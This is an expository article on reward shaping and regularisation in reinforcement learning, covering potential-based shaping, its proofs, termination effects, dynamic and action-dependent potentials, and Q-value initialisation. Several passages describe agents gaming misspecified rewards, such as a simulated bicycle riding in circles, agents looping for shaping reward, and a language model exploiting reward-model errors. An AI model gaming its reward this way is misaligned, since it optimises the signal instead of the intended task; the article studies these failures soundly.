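# Theory of reward shaping and regularisation in reinforcement learning

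## Rewards, policies and why designers add extra terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that follows each action, and the designer of the task decides how to compute it. In principle the agent needs only the task reward, which is the measure the designer will use to judge the finished agent. On hard tasks, designers usually add other terms. Reward shaping rewards the agent for signs of progress, and an exploration bonus rewards it for reaching unfamiliar situations. A regulariser applies to how the agent chooses its actions, rewarding varied choices or penalising departures from some earlier behaviour. Each added term changes the problem that the agent solves in training, although the designer still wants it to solve the original one.

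### A corridor with trapdoors

An agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 20. Every cell has two levers. One opens the way to the next cell, and the other opens a trapdoor and ends the attempt. The correct lever varies from cell to cell, and the agent does not know in advance which it is. The agent earns a reward of 1 for entering cell 20 and nothing for anything else.

This is a small Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning. An MDP consists of states (the cells), actions (the levers), the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The return of an attempt is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which weights a reward t steps away by γᵗ. The value function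 V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and the Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following the policy.

If γ is 0.95 and the policy always pulls the right lever, cell 19 is worth 1, cell 18 is worth 0.95, and the starting cell is worth 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38. If the policy instead flips a coin in every cell, the starting cell is worth about 0.0000004.

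The best achievable Q-function, written Q*, satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and E stands for the average over where the action may lead. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best that can follow. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out how to solve the equation when the transition probabilities are known: start from any guess, apply the right-hand side over and over, and the error shrinks at least by a factor γ each round. The number of rounds therefore grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ), which is 20 here and serves as a measure of the horizon, the number of steps ahead that matter. In the corridor, starting from zeros, round one gives the correct value to the right lever in cell 19, round two to the one in cell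 18, and so on back to the start. Chi and colleagues also recall a classical fact that matters below: whatever the reward, some deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state, is optimal from every state at once.

### What makes the corridor hard

A learner does not know the transition probabilities and must learn from its own attempts. If it pulls levers at random in a corridor of length 20, it reaches the goal with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about once in a million attempts. A corridor of length H takes about 2ᴴ attempts. This is called the problem of sparse reward, because every return is zero until the first success and the learner cannot tell which policies are better.

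After the first success, the learner faces another difficulty, credit assignment, which means working out which of the many earlier actions earned the reward. A learner that updates its Q-function one step at a time will raise its estimate only for the last lever it pulled, because that was the only action followed immediately by anything of value. The information then moves back one cell at a time over later attempts. In richer tasks, many of the actions before a success were irrelevant and some were mistakes, so the learner must also distinguish these from the actions that helped.

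Theorists measure the cost of learning in two ways. Sample complexity is the number of interactions a learner needs before it has a near-optimal policy. Regret is the reward it forgoes along the way. Over K attempts with policies π₁ to π_K, all starting from state s₁,

Regret(K) = Σₖ [ V*(s₁) − V^πₖ(s₁) ]

where V* is the value under the best policy. Each failed attempt in the corridor adds about 0.38, so a coin-flipping learner can expect to run up a regret of some 400,000 before its first success.

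A learner can do far better by recording which levers it has tried in which cells and heading for the untried ones. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) cites an upper bound for one such algorithm in tasks without randomness. The bound is the number of states times the number of actions times the number of steps in an episode. For the corridor, counting the trapdoor as a state, that is 22 × 2 × 20 = 880 steps.

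The saving depends on the corridor having few states. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any learning algorithm, and any number of actions A and steps H, there is a task on which the algorithm needs about H·Aᴴ/2 steps for an even chance of finding the best policy. With two actions and twenty steps, that is about ten million steps. In such a task, only one sequence of actions earns a reward. If each sequence also leads to its own states, nothing learned from one helps with another. Avoiding this search requires prior knowledge of the task, and an extra reward is one way to supply it.

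### Shaping rewards, and the case of OpenAI Five

A shaping reward F depends on the state, the action and the next state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes an agent that trains on r + F while the designer still judges it on r alone. Suppose the designer of the corridor adds a reward of 0.1 for every cell the agent enters. A learner that repeats any action that has earned a reward, and otherwise flips a coin, now gets through after about twenty failed attempts on average, compared with about a million before. The extra reward does no harm here because the agent cannot turn back and collect it twice.

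*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a much larger example, OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play Dota 2. In this video game, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a building in the other's base. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions two games to none, in a version limited to 17 of the 117 heroes. A typical game lasts about 45 minutes and takes some 20,000 actions, compared with roughly 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go, and the task reward depends only on whether the team wins. At γ = 0.9993, the setting for part of the training, a win 20,000 steps away counts for less than a millionth as much as an immediate win.

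At the start of the project, the team wrote a table of rewards based on its members' knowledge of the game. Winning earned 5 points, each unit of gold earned 0.006, and a hero's death lost 1 point. Destroying a defensive tower earned between 2.25 and 4.5 points. Destroying a barracks nominally earned 6, more than the win itself, but every reward except the one for winning was multiplied by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Because five heroes act at once, the team also had to decide which hero deserved the credit. Early in training, each hero mostly kept the rewards it had earned, which made the signal clearer. The team later moved towards sharing all rewards equally.

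Berner and colleagues say they used the table to help with credit assignment. They modelled it loosely on potential-based shaping, a form of F that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but add that "the guarantees therein do not apply here". To test the table's effect, they ran a smaller experiment that rewarded only wins and losses, with the horizon lengthened to an hour. Somewhat to their surprise, the agent still learned to beat a hand-scripted opponent consistently, though it needed far more experience to do so than an agent trained with the table.

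It is harder to tell whether the table also changed what the agent was learning to do, but an accidental finding suggests it may have. While debugging, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero made the agent stronger, so that it won about 55% of games against the unaltered version. The change had barely affected the shaped reward, and Berner and colleagues believe this is why training had never found the improvement.

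Theorem proving is another current example. The task reward comes at the end of a proof and depends on whether a computer accepts it. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a desirable additional local signal, which is positive for each step before the first error, negative at that error and zero afterwards. Here too, the signal follows the pattern of potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee, because the construction requires a value function that nobody has.

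### Regularisers, which depend on the policy

A regulariser is a function of the policy itself. The commonest is the entropy bonus. The entropy of a policy in state s is

−Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

which is zero if the policy always picks the same action and largest if it picks all of them equally often. OpenAI Five had such a bonus alongside its table, to stop the policy from settling too early on a mediocre way of playing. Its strength, the temperature τ, started at 0.01 and came down to 0.001 later in training. In tests of early training a weaker bonus slowed learning because the agent explored less, and a stronger one did much more damage because the agent acted too randomly.

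The formula for entropy is an average: the average of −log π(a|s) over actions drawn from the policy. Adding τ times the entropy in every state therefore gives the same expected total as adding −τ log π(a|s) to the reward for every action taken:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − τ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ) ]

The entropy bonus, −τ log π(a|s), is larger for actions the policy seldom takes, but unlike an ordinary shaping reward, it changes whenever the policy does. For example, in a single choice between two levers with no task reward and τ = 1, a policy that pulls the left lever 90% of the time earns −log 0.9, about 0.11, for a left pull and −log 0.1, about 2.30, for a right pull. If those rewards were fixed, the best policy would be to pull right every time. But under the entropy bonus, a policy that always pulls right earns −log 1, which is zero. The even split earns the most, about 0.69 per pull. Fixed rewards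 could not make the even split the only optimal policy, because at least one deterministic policy is always optimal under fixed rewards.

The other common regulariser is the KL penalty, a charge for differing from a fixed reference policy π_ref. The charge in state s is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σₐ π(a|s) log [ π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ]

which is zero when the two policies agree. It is a standard part of training language models on human preferences. There the policy is the language model, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward comes from a second model that has learned to predict which responses people prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the language model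 as it stood before this stage. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which traces the objective to control theory and its use in language models to work by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, adds that without the penalty nothing in the objective refers to the original model, so training may wipe out what that model had learned. In practice the reward model's score usually arrives once, at the end of a response, while the penalty is spread over the tokens as a negative reward of τ(log π − log π_ref) on each.

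Software can treat the KL penalty as a reward because part of the penalty's gradient is zero. Policy-gradient methods improve a policy by following the gradient of expected reward with respect to the policy's parameters. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) splits the gradient of the KL divergence into two parts. The first comes from the change in how often the policy picks each action, with the log-ratio held fixed as a reward would be. The second comes from the change in the log-ratio itself and equals the sum of the changes in all the action probabilities, which is zero because probabilities always add up to one. For a single update, the log-ratio therefore behaves like an ordinary reward, provided the software recomputes it for the next one. This also explains a warning in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) that differentiating the log-ratio on tokens already sampled does not generally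 give the gradient of the KL divergence. If the tokens come from the current policy, that procedure keeps only the second part, which averages to zero.

### Why designers prefer hand-made rewards

Since random exploration can be exponentially slow, theorists have mostly studied systematic exploration, typically by adding a bonus for rarely visited states. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that much applied work instead relies on hand-designed rewards and uses no dedicated exploration method. They add that these rewards seldom take the potential-based form that would make them safe.

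Gupta and colleagues' explanation is that even the best general-purpose exploration must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once. That is easy in a corridor of 21 cells, but some of the 155 benchmark environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tabulated have over 100 million states. A designer who knows roughly where the goal lies can spare the agent from visiting most of them. This explanation seems right for the worst case, but the worst case is a poor guide to ordinary tasks. PPO, a widely used algorithm that explores randomly, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 95 of those 155 environments.

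Hand-designed rewards mostly come from trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) surveyed teams that had published driving systems, and all eight that replied had adjusted the reward until the result looked satisfactory. In a later survey of 24 expert practitioners by Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 92% had designed their latest reward this way. Language models now do some of this work, but the process of proposing a reward, training on it and revising it is the same. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on how the reward is written. In one run, a language model wrote eight reward functions for teaching a simulated robot to press a button, and each was used to train a policy for a million steps. The policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

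An extra term should speed up learning and also leave the intended policy optimal. Booth and colleagues also asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and the aim was to keep it fed for as many steps as possible. The optimal policy for 53% of the experts' rewards differed significantly from what they intended. The experts tended to score how good each situation looked, whereas the algorithm adds the scores up over time. If the agent gets at least as much reward for being hungry but not thirsty as for being fed, its best policy is to stay at the water and drink.

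For every extra term, designers therefore need to establish separately whether it changes which policy is best and whether it makes a good policy easier to find. A regulariser usually does change the best policy, so they also need to ask by how much. For shaping, Bahrpeyma finds established conditions under which the best policy stays the same, but much less theory on when the shaped task is easier to learn.

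## Potential-based shaping and when the best policy stays the same

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest. The learning algorithm had worked properly, since circling was a good way to earn the reward that the designers had specified.

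Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the fault with a simple corridor of four cells. It has no trapdoors, and the agent can walk forwards or back. Each step between cells gives a reward of −1, leaving through the far end gives 100, and there is no discounting (γ = 1), so walking straight out gives a total of 97. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every step forward from one cell to the next. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so a round trip adds 1 to the total. Walking straight out now gives 106, but making one round trip first gives 107. However many round trips the agent makes before it leaves, one more would increase the total, so no policy that ever leaves is optimal.

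The fix is to subtract the bonus when the agent steps back. Suppose the four cells are numbered 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the change in number is added to the reward at every step. A step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back now earns an extra −3, so a round trip has a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added the bonus. If the exit is also numbered 9, the last step earns nothing extra, and every walk from the first cell to the exit earns the same extra 9 in total, regardless of detours.

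### The theorem and two ways to prove it

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and the shaping reward for a move from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A policy is then optimal for r + F exactly when it is optimal for r. This property, called policy invariance, holds for any transition probabilities and task reward. A poorly chosen potential may slow learning, but it cannot change which policy is best. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace this half of the theorem to work by Porteus in 1975.

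One proof adds up the shaping rewards along a path. Over the first three steps, with discounting, they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The discounted sum of shaping rewards telescopes: every intermediate potential appears twice, with opposite signs, and cancels. After T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose where it starts, so shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return and cannot change how the policies rank.

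The name "potential" comes from physics, and *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes the comparison exact. The energy needed to carry a weight up a hill depends on the heights of the two ends, not the route between them. Similarly, the shaping reward an agent collects between two states depends only on those states and, because of discounting, on the number of steps taken.

The cancellation relies on the factor γ in front of Φ(s′). A designer who leaves it out in a discounted task pays the agent, over an endless attempt,

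−Φ(s₀) + (1−γ) [ Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + … ]

The second term rewards the agent for being in states with high potential, and it differs from policy to policy. With the γ in place, a loop can still produce shaping reward. For example, at γ = 0.95, a two-step loop from a state with potential −10 yields 0.975. But the shaping reward from that state onwards adds up to 10 whatever the agent does, so the loop only provides part of that total early. Bahrpeyma likewise notes that loops may produce shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

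The other proof, which Klassen sets out line by line, goes through the Bellman equation. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides of it, then add γΦ(s′) inside the average and take it away again:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max over a′ of ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The term Φ(s′) can move inside the maximum because it is the same for every action a′. The result is the Bellman equation for the reward r + F, with Q* − Φ as the Q-function. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so the best Q-function for the shaped task is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best in each state.

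Shaping lowers the value of state s by Φ(s) under any policy, not only an optimal one. A policy therefore falls short of the best by the same amount in both tasks. If it comes within 0.01 of the best on the shaped reward, it also comes within 0.01 on the task reward. This matters because learners usually stop at a policy that is only nearly optimal.

Other shaping rewards can preserve the optimal policy and still make a bad policy nearly optimal. In the four-cell corridor with the one-sided bonus of 3 and γ = 0.995, discounting limits the gain from endless looping enough that walking straight out is again the best policy. It is worth about 104.5 on the shaped reward, while walking back and forth forever is worth about 100.8, less than 4% lower. On the task reward, the same two policies are worth 95.5 and −200.

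### When other forms are safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If F does not have the potential-based form, then there are some transition probabilities and some task reward for which a policy that is optimal with shaping is not optimal without it. Their abstract adds the condition "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

Jenner and colleagues give the argument in two steps. Suppose the discounted total of F from each state s is the same along every path, and call this total G(s). Taking one step along any path gives G(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γG(s′), and setting Φ = −G turns this into F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). So a shaping reward is potential-based if its total from each state doesn't depend on the path. If F is not potential-based, there must therefore be two paths from the same state with different totals, say 5 and 3. If the agent can choose between these paths and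 the task reward favours the second by 1, shaping makes the agent prefer the first.

The original proof assumed that the designer could rule out no transitions. Designers generally know more than this, for instance that a robot cannot jump across a room. Jenner and colleagues showed that such knowledge rarely helps. The converse still holds when the designer knows which transitions are impossible, provided that the remaining ones have "distinguishing actions". This means that wherever a state can lead to two different next states, it must be possible for one action to lead to the first and another to the second.

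The necessity result applies to shaping rewards that have to be safe in every task, so a reward that is not potential-based may still be harmless in a particular task. The one-sided bonus of 3 leaves the best policy unchanged at γ = 0.995, but at γ = 0.999 looping forever is worth more than walking out (about 501 against about 106). The bonus in the one-way trapdoor corridor does no harm at any γ. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, proved that in any non-trivial environment some shaping rewards preserve the optimal policies without being potential-based. One example is a small bonus for every action that was already optimal.

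Grześ (2017) explains in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* why the safe exceptions depend on the task. He counts how often a policy takes each action in each state, weighting later visits less. These counts obey a conservation law: the visits to a state equal the times the agent starts there plus γ times the transitions into it. When F is potential-based, this law cancels the counts out of the total shaping reward. With any other F, the counts remain, and a policy can generally earn more by changing them. A designer can prevent this by tuning F to the transition probabilities, for example by giving every action in every state the same expected shaping reward, but an F tuned to one task may fail in another.

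For a single task with known transition probabilities, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out every change of reward that leaves the set of optimal policies as it was. A new reward r′ qualifies if there is a function Ψ on the states for which

E[ r′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal under the old reward. Ψ is then the best value function for the new reward, and the condition amounts to a Bellman equation in which the same actions as before reach the maximum. It is not much use as a recipe, since a designer would have to know the optimal actions in order to check it. But it does show how much freedom there is in one task compared with all tasks.

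Two simpler changes are more useful to a designer. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant preserves the optimal policies in every task, as potential-based shaping does. Redistributing the reward over next states is safe only while the transition probabilities stay the same. Suppose a lever leads to cell A or cell B with equal probability. A reward of 100 for arriving in A and −100 for arriving in B keeps the lever's expected reward at zero, so every Q-value is unchanged. If the designer trained the agent in a simulator with these probabilities but the real lever always leads to A, the same reward function gives 100 per pull. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the probabilities change for every state and action, a redistribution that was harmless can make any policy look optimal.

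Potential-based shaping also preserves the soft-optimal policy, which maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. The shaping terms telescope, so they add the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to the total for every policy and leave the entropy bonus unchanged. Rescaling the reward, however, does change the soft-optimal policy. Doubling the reward while keeping the temperature τ fixed has the same effect as halving τ, which makes the policy less random.

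### Where an attempt ends

The telescoping sum leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) behind, and the proof disposes of this term by letting the attempt run for ever. Most training consists of attempts that stop. Grześ showed that if an attempt ends after N steps, its shaped return is

(original return) + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The final state s_N depends on the agent's actions, so the middle term can change the best policy. Suppose γ = 1 and an agent can leave by one of two exits. The first gives a reward of 10 and has potential 0, and the second gives a reward of 8 and has potential 5. With shaping, the returns are 10 − Φ(s₀) and 13 − Φ(s₀), so the agent learns to take the second exit, which is worse. In Grześ's example, the exits give rewards of 100 and 0 and have potentials of 10 and 1,000. Shaping makes the exit with no reward the preferred one whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

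His remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an attempt ends. The final step then cancels the shaping reward the agent gained on the way. In the four-cell corridor, the agent collects 3 three times and loses 9 at the exit, for a total of 97, the same as without shaping. He had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but that leaves a term equal to the potential of the state just before the exit, and the agent also controls which state that is.

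Giving all the exits the same potential is also safe if there is no discounting, which is why the 9 at the end of the corridor did no harm. With γ below 1, a common exit potential C leaves a term γᴺC in the return of an attempt that lasts N steps. If C is positive, this term is larger for shorter attempts, which gives the agent an extra reason to finish quickly.

Time limits raise the same issue. If the software cuts every attempt off after 1,000 steps, the potential of the state the agent is in at that point must count as zero. The same state can keep its usual potential in another attempt where the agent only passes through it.

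Adding a constant c to every reward can also break this rule, though it doesn't look like shaping. It is equivalent to potential-based shaping with the constant potential −c/(1−γ), so it doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends. In a task that does end, the potential at the end is not zero, and the best policy can change. If a designer adds 2 to every reward in the undiscounted corridor, the reward for each step changes from −1 to 1, and the best policy is never to leave.

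With several agents, the equivalent of an optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria, but Grześ shows that this guarantee also requires final states to have zero potential. His example is a two-step game for two agents with outcomes worth 10, 9 and −10. The policies that lead to −10 are not an equilibrium, because one of the agents can avoid that outcome by making a different first move. They become an equilibrium if that final state is given a large enough potential.

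### Potentials that depend on the action

A potential on states can express that one place is better than another. Advice often takes the form that one action is better than another, and in 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the construction to cover it. Their shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The sum telescopes as before, but it leaves −Φ(s, a), which varies with the action. The Q-values of a state therefore no longer shift together.

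Suppose the left lever is truly worth 1.0 and the right lever 0.8, and the adviser correctly gives the left lever a potential of 0.5 and the right lever none. Shaping subtracts each action's potential from its Q-value, so the shaped Q-values are 0.5 and 0.8, and an agent that picks the highest one pulls the wrong lever. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) recount in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the agent can correct this by choosing the action that maximises the shaped Q-value plus Φ(s, a), which here restores the values to 1.0 and 0.8. Policy invariance therefore depends on how the agent selects its actions as well as on the form of the reward, and adding F to the reward without changing the rest of the algorithm is not enough.

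### Potentials that change during training

A good potential is hard to write down in advance, and designers may want to improve it as training goes on, for instance by deriving it from what the agent has learned so far. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is possible if each potential enters the sum at the right moment. Write Φₜ for the potential in force at step t. The shaping reward for that step is

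Fₜ = γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ)

When the potential changes over time, the shaping term uses Φₜ for the state the agent leaves at step t and Φₜ₊₁ for the state it enters. The next step subtracts the same value of Φₜ₊₁, so the terms cancel in pairs and only −Φ₀(s₀) remains. If the shaping term uses Φₜ for both states, it adds one value when the agent enters a state and subtracts a different one when the agent leaves, and the differences accumulate along the path.

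Potentials must still stay bounded over time in a task without end, and the final potential must still not depend on the agent's actions in a task that ends. Bahrpeyma cautions that if the potential depends on the learner's parameters or stored experience, the shaped task is an MDP only if those quantities are part of the state. A guarantee for that enlarged process does not by itself apply to the original task. Changing the potential on a schedule fixed in advance does not cause this problem.

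Many algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. If the potential changes after a transition is stored, the transition's shaping reward is out of date. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating it, one of which is wrong.

Two neighbouring cells A and B have potentials 0 and 3, and γ is 1. A round trip from A to B and back earns shaping rewards of 3 and then −3, which sum to 0. Later in training, both potentials rise by 2, to 2 and 5. If the program recomputes the potential of the state the agent enters but uses the old recorded potential of the state it leaves, the trip to B earns 5 − 0 = 5 and the trip back earns 2 − 3 = −1. The round trip now earns 4, so the agent has the same reason to go in circles as the one on the bicycle.

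If the program recomputes both potentials from the current Φ, the rewards are 3 and −3 again and the loop earns nothing. While Φ stays fixed, the agent faces an ordinary task to which the 1999 theorem applies. But each time Φ changes, so do all the rewards in the buffer, and the agent faces a new task. These tasks all have the same best policy, but the theorem does not cover whether a neural network will converge when the values it is fitting keep changing.

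### Turning any advice into a potential

People find it easier to reward what they like than to devise a potential. In 2015 Harutyunyan, Devlin, Vrancx and Nowé proposed a method that would accept any reward function as advice and convert it into a potential automatically. They called it dynamic potential-based advice. Let A(s, a) be the reward that an adviser would give for action a in state s. Alongside its usual Q-function, the agent learns a second one, Φ, for the reward −A. Once Φ has settled,

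Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

on average, and rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a). The left side is the action-dependent shaping reward of Wiewiora and colleagues, and it equals the advice. The method thus pays the agent exactly what the adviser wanted while keeping the form that was supposed to be safe.

An action-dependent potential keeps the best policy the same only if the agent adds the potential back when choosing an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the amount to add back was the initial potential Φ₀, so starting it at zero would make the correction unnecessary. Their agent, given good advice, learned faster than one without advice in two tests, a 20-by-20 grid and a pole balanced on a moving cart.

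Behboudian and colleagues found the mistake. For an agent in state s at step t, the telescoping sum begins at t and leaves −Φₜ(s, a), the potential at that time. The correction with Φ₀ is therefore right only for the first action the agent ever takes. After that, an agent that adds nothing back optimises the task reward plus the advice, as it would with any arbitrary bonus. The converse theorem was already a reason to doubt the method, since it rules out any method that adds arbitrary rewards and is safe in every task.

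Behboudian and colleagues tested this in a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, γ = 0.3, and an adviser who gave 1 for every move away from the goal. From a cell beside the goal, entering it earns 1 and ends the attempt, while stepping away also earns 1 and lets the agent return and repeat the move. Over 50 runs, the agent with dynamic advice did not converge to the shortest path. It still failed when made to explore more at the start. An agent that added back the current potential found the shortest path despite the bad advice.

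When the adviser instead rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no adviser. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to timing. Positive advice makes Φ increasingly negative as training proceeds. The agent adds back the latest, most negative value, but the shaping rewards it has learned from so far reflect earlier, less negative ones. The correction therefore removes more encouragement than the shaping had supplied, for exactly the actions the adviser recommended.

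Their own method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its ordinary Q-function from the task reward only, and learns Φ from the advice separately. When it acts greedily, it picks the action that maximises

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The minus sign is there because Φ comes from the negative of the advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each attempt until it reaches zero. From then on the advice has no influence, and given enough further exploration the agent converges to the policy it would have found without advice. In the small grid, PIES reached the shortest path even with the bad adviser. With good advice, it learned slightly faster than an agent without advice in the small grid, and it also learned faster in the larger grid and with the pole.

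The result depends on how quickly the advice fades, which C controls. Behboudian and colleagues knew whether the advice was good when they chose C, and in the small grid they used 50 for the good adviser and 5 for the bad one. A designer who does not know the quality of the advice has to guess. A wrong guess slows learning but does not change the final policy, as long as training continues well after ξ reaches zero.

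Fading can also remove the shaping while the agent still needs it. Forbes and colleagues applied PIES and two other corrections that preserve the optimal policies to an agent with a novelty bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. None of the three outperformed the same agent with an uncorrected bonus.

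## Shaping as a change of starting values

Policy invariance determines which policy a learner should end up with, but not how long it will take to get there. For learners that store their values in a table, Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based rewards have exactly the same effect throughout training as leaving the rewards alone and adding the potential Φ to the table before training starts.

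### The same updates from a different start

The proof concerns Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it computes the error

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and adds a fraction α of it, the learning rate, to Q(s, a). Take one learner with table Q that receives the shaping rewards, and another with table Q′ that does not. The second table starts with Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s). Suppose this relation holds at some point in training and both learners then process the same step. The unshaped learner's error is

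r + γ · max Q′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a) = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

because Φ(s′) comes out of the maximum, as in the proof of policy invariance. The right-hand side is the shaped learner's error. Both tables change by the same amount, so the relation still holds after the step, and by induction it holds throughout training.

For example, let γ = 0.95 and α = 0.5, and let the agent step without reward from a state with potential 2 to one with potential 4. The shaped learner, starting from zeros, receives a shaping reward of 0.95 × 4 − 2 = 1.8 and raises its entry from 0 to 0.9. The unshaped learner, whose entries start at 2 and 4, computes the same error of 1.8 and raises its entry from 2 to 2.9.

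The induction assumes that both learners go through the same experiences. They are equally likely to go through any given sequence of experiences if their rule for choosing actions depends only on the differences between the Q-values in a state, since adding Φ(s) to all of them doesn't change the differences. Nearly all the usual rules meet this condition, including the greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest Q-value, and the ε-greedy rule, which does the same except for a fraction ε of random actions. A rule that chose actions with probability proportional to their Q-values would not. Given values of 1 and 3, it would choose the second action 75% of the time, but only 54% of the time after adding 10 to both.

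In a table, then, a potential is a first guess at the values. Wiewiora advises writing this guess into the table instead of using shaping rewards. Under standard conditions, Q-learning converges to the correct values from any starting table if it keeps trying every action, so a bad guess doesn't change the final values, but it can greatly affect how long learning takes.

### Optimistic and pessimistic guesses

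A starting value is optimistic if it lies above the true best value and pessimistic if it lies below. The corridor with twenty trapdoors illustrates the effects of both. Suppose a greedy learner has α = 1, so that each update overwrites the old entry, and every entry starts at 1. Pulling a trapdoor lever lowers its entry to 0, and the agent never pulls it again. Pulling a correct lever for the first time usually lowers its entry to 0.95, so on its next visit the agent tries the other lever if it has not yet done so. The agent therefore falls through each trapdoor at most once and reaches the goal by the 21st attempt.

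If every entry starts at 0, the table does not change before the first success, so the agent chooses levers at random for about a million attempts. Starting at −1 is worse. The first trapdoor raises its lever's entry to 0, which is higher than the entry for the correct lever beside it, so the agent pulls the same trapdoor lever on every later attempt. It avoids this only if it guesses right in all twenty cells the first time through.

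Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, proved the general pattern for deterministic tasks in which the agent must find a goal that always remains reachable. If the reward is 1 at the goal and all Q-values start at zero, Q-learning walks at random, and the average number of steps to the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states n. If the Q-values start at one, it needs at most on the order of n³ steps. Starting at zero is also enough if every step gives a reward of −1, because zero is then an optimistic value. Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, showed that no method that starts without knowledge of the task can improve on the order of n³ in the worst case, even if it builds a map as it explores, although a map can help a great deal in particular tasks.

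Whether a starting value is optimistic therefore depends on the rewards. If every step short of the goal earns r, the threshold is r/(1−γ), the value of collecting r forever. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat show in *Reward function and initial values* that the first update away from the goal lowers entries that start above this threshold, which sends the agent towards untried actions. The update raises entries that start below it, and the agent then keeps returning to states it already knows. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of −1 per step, the threshold is −10, so a starting value of zero is well above it.

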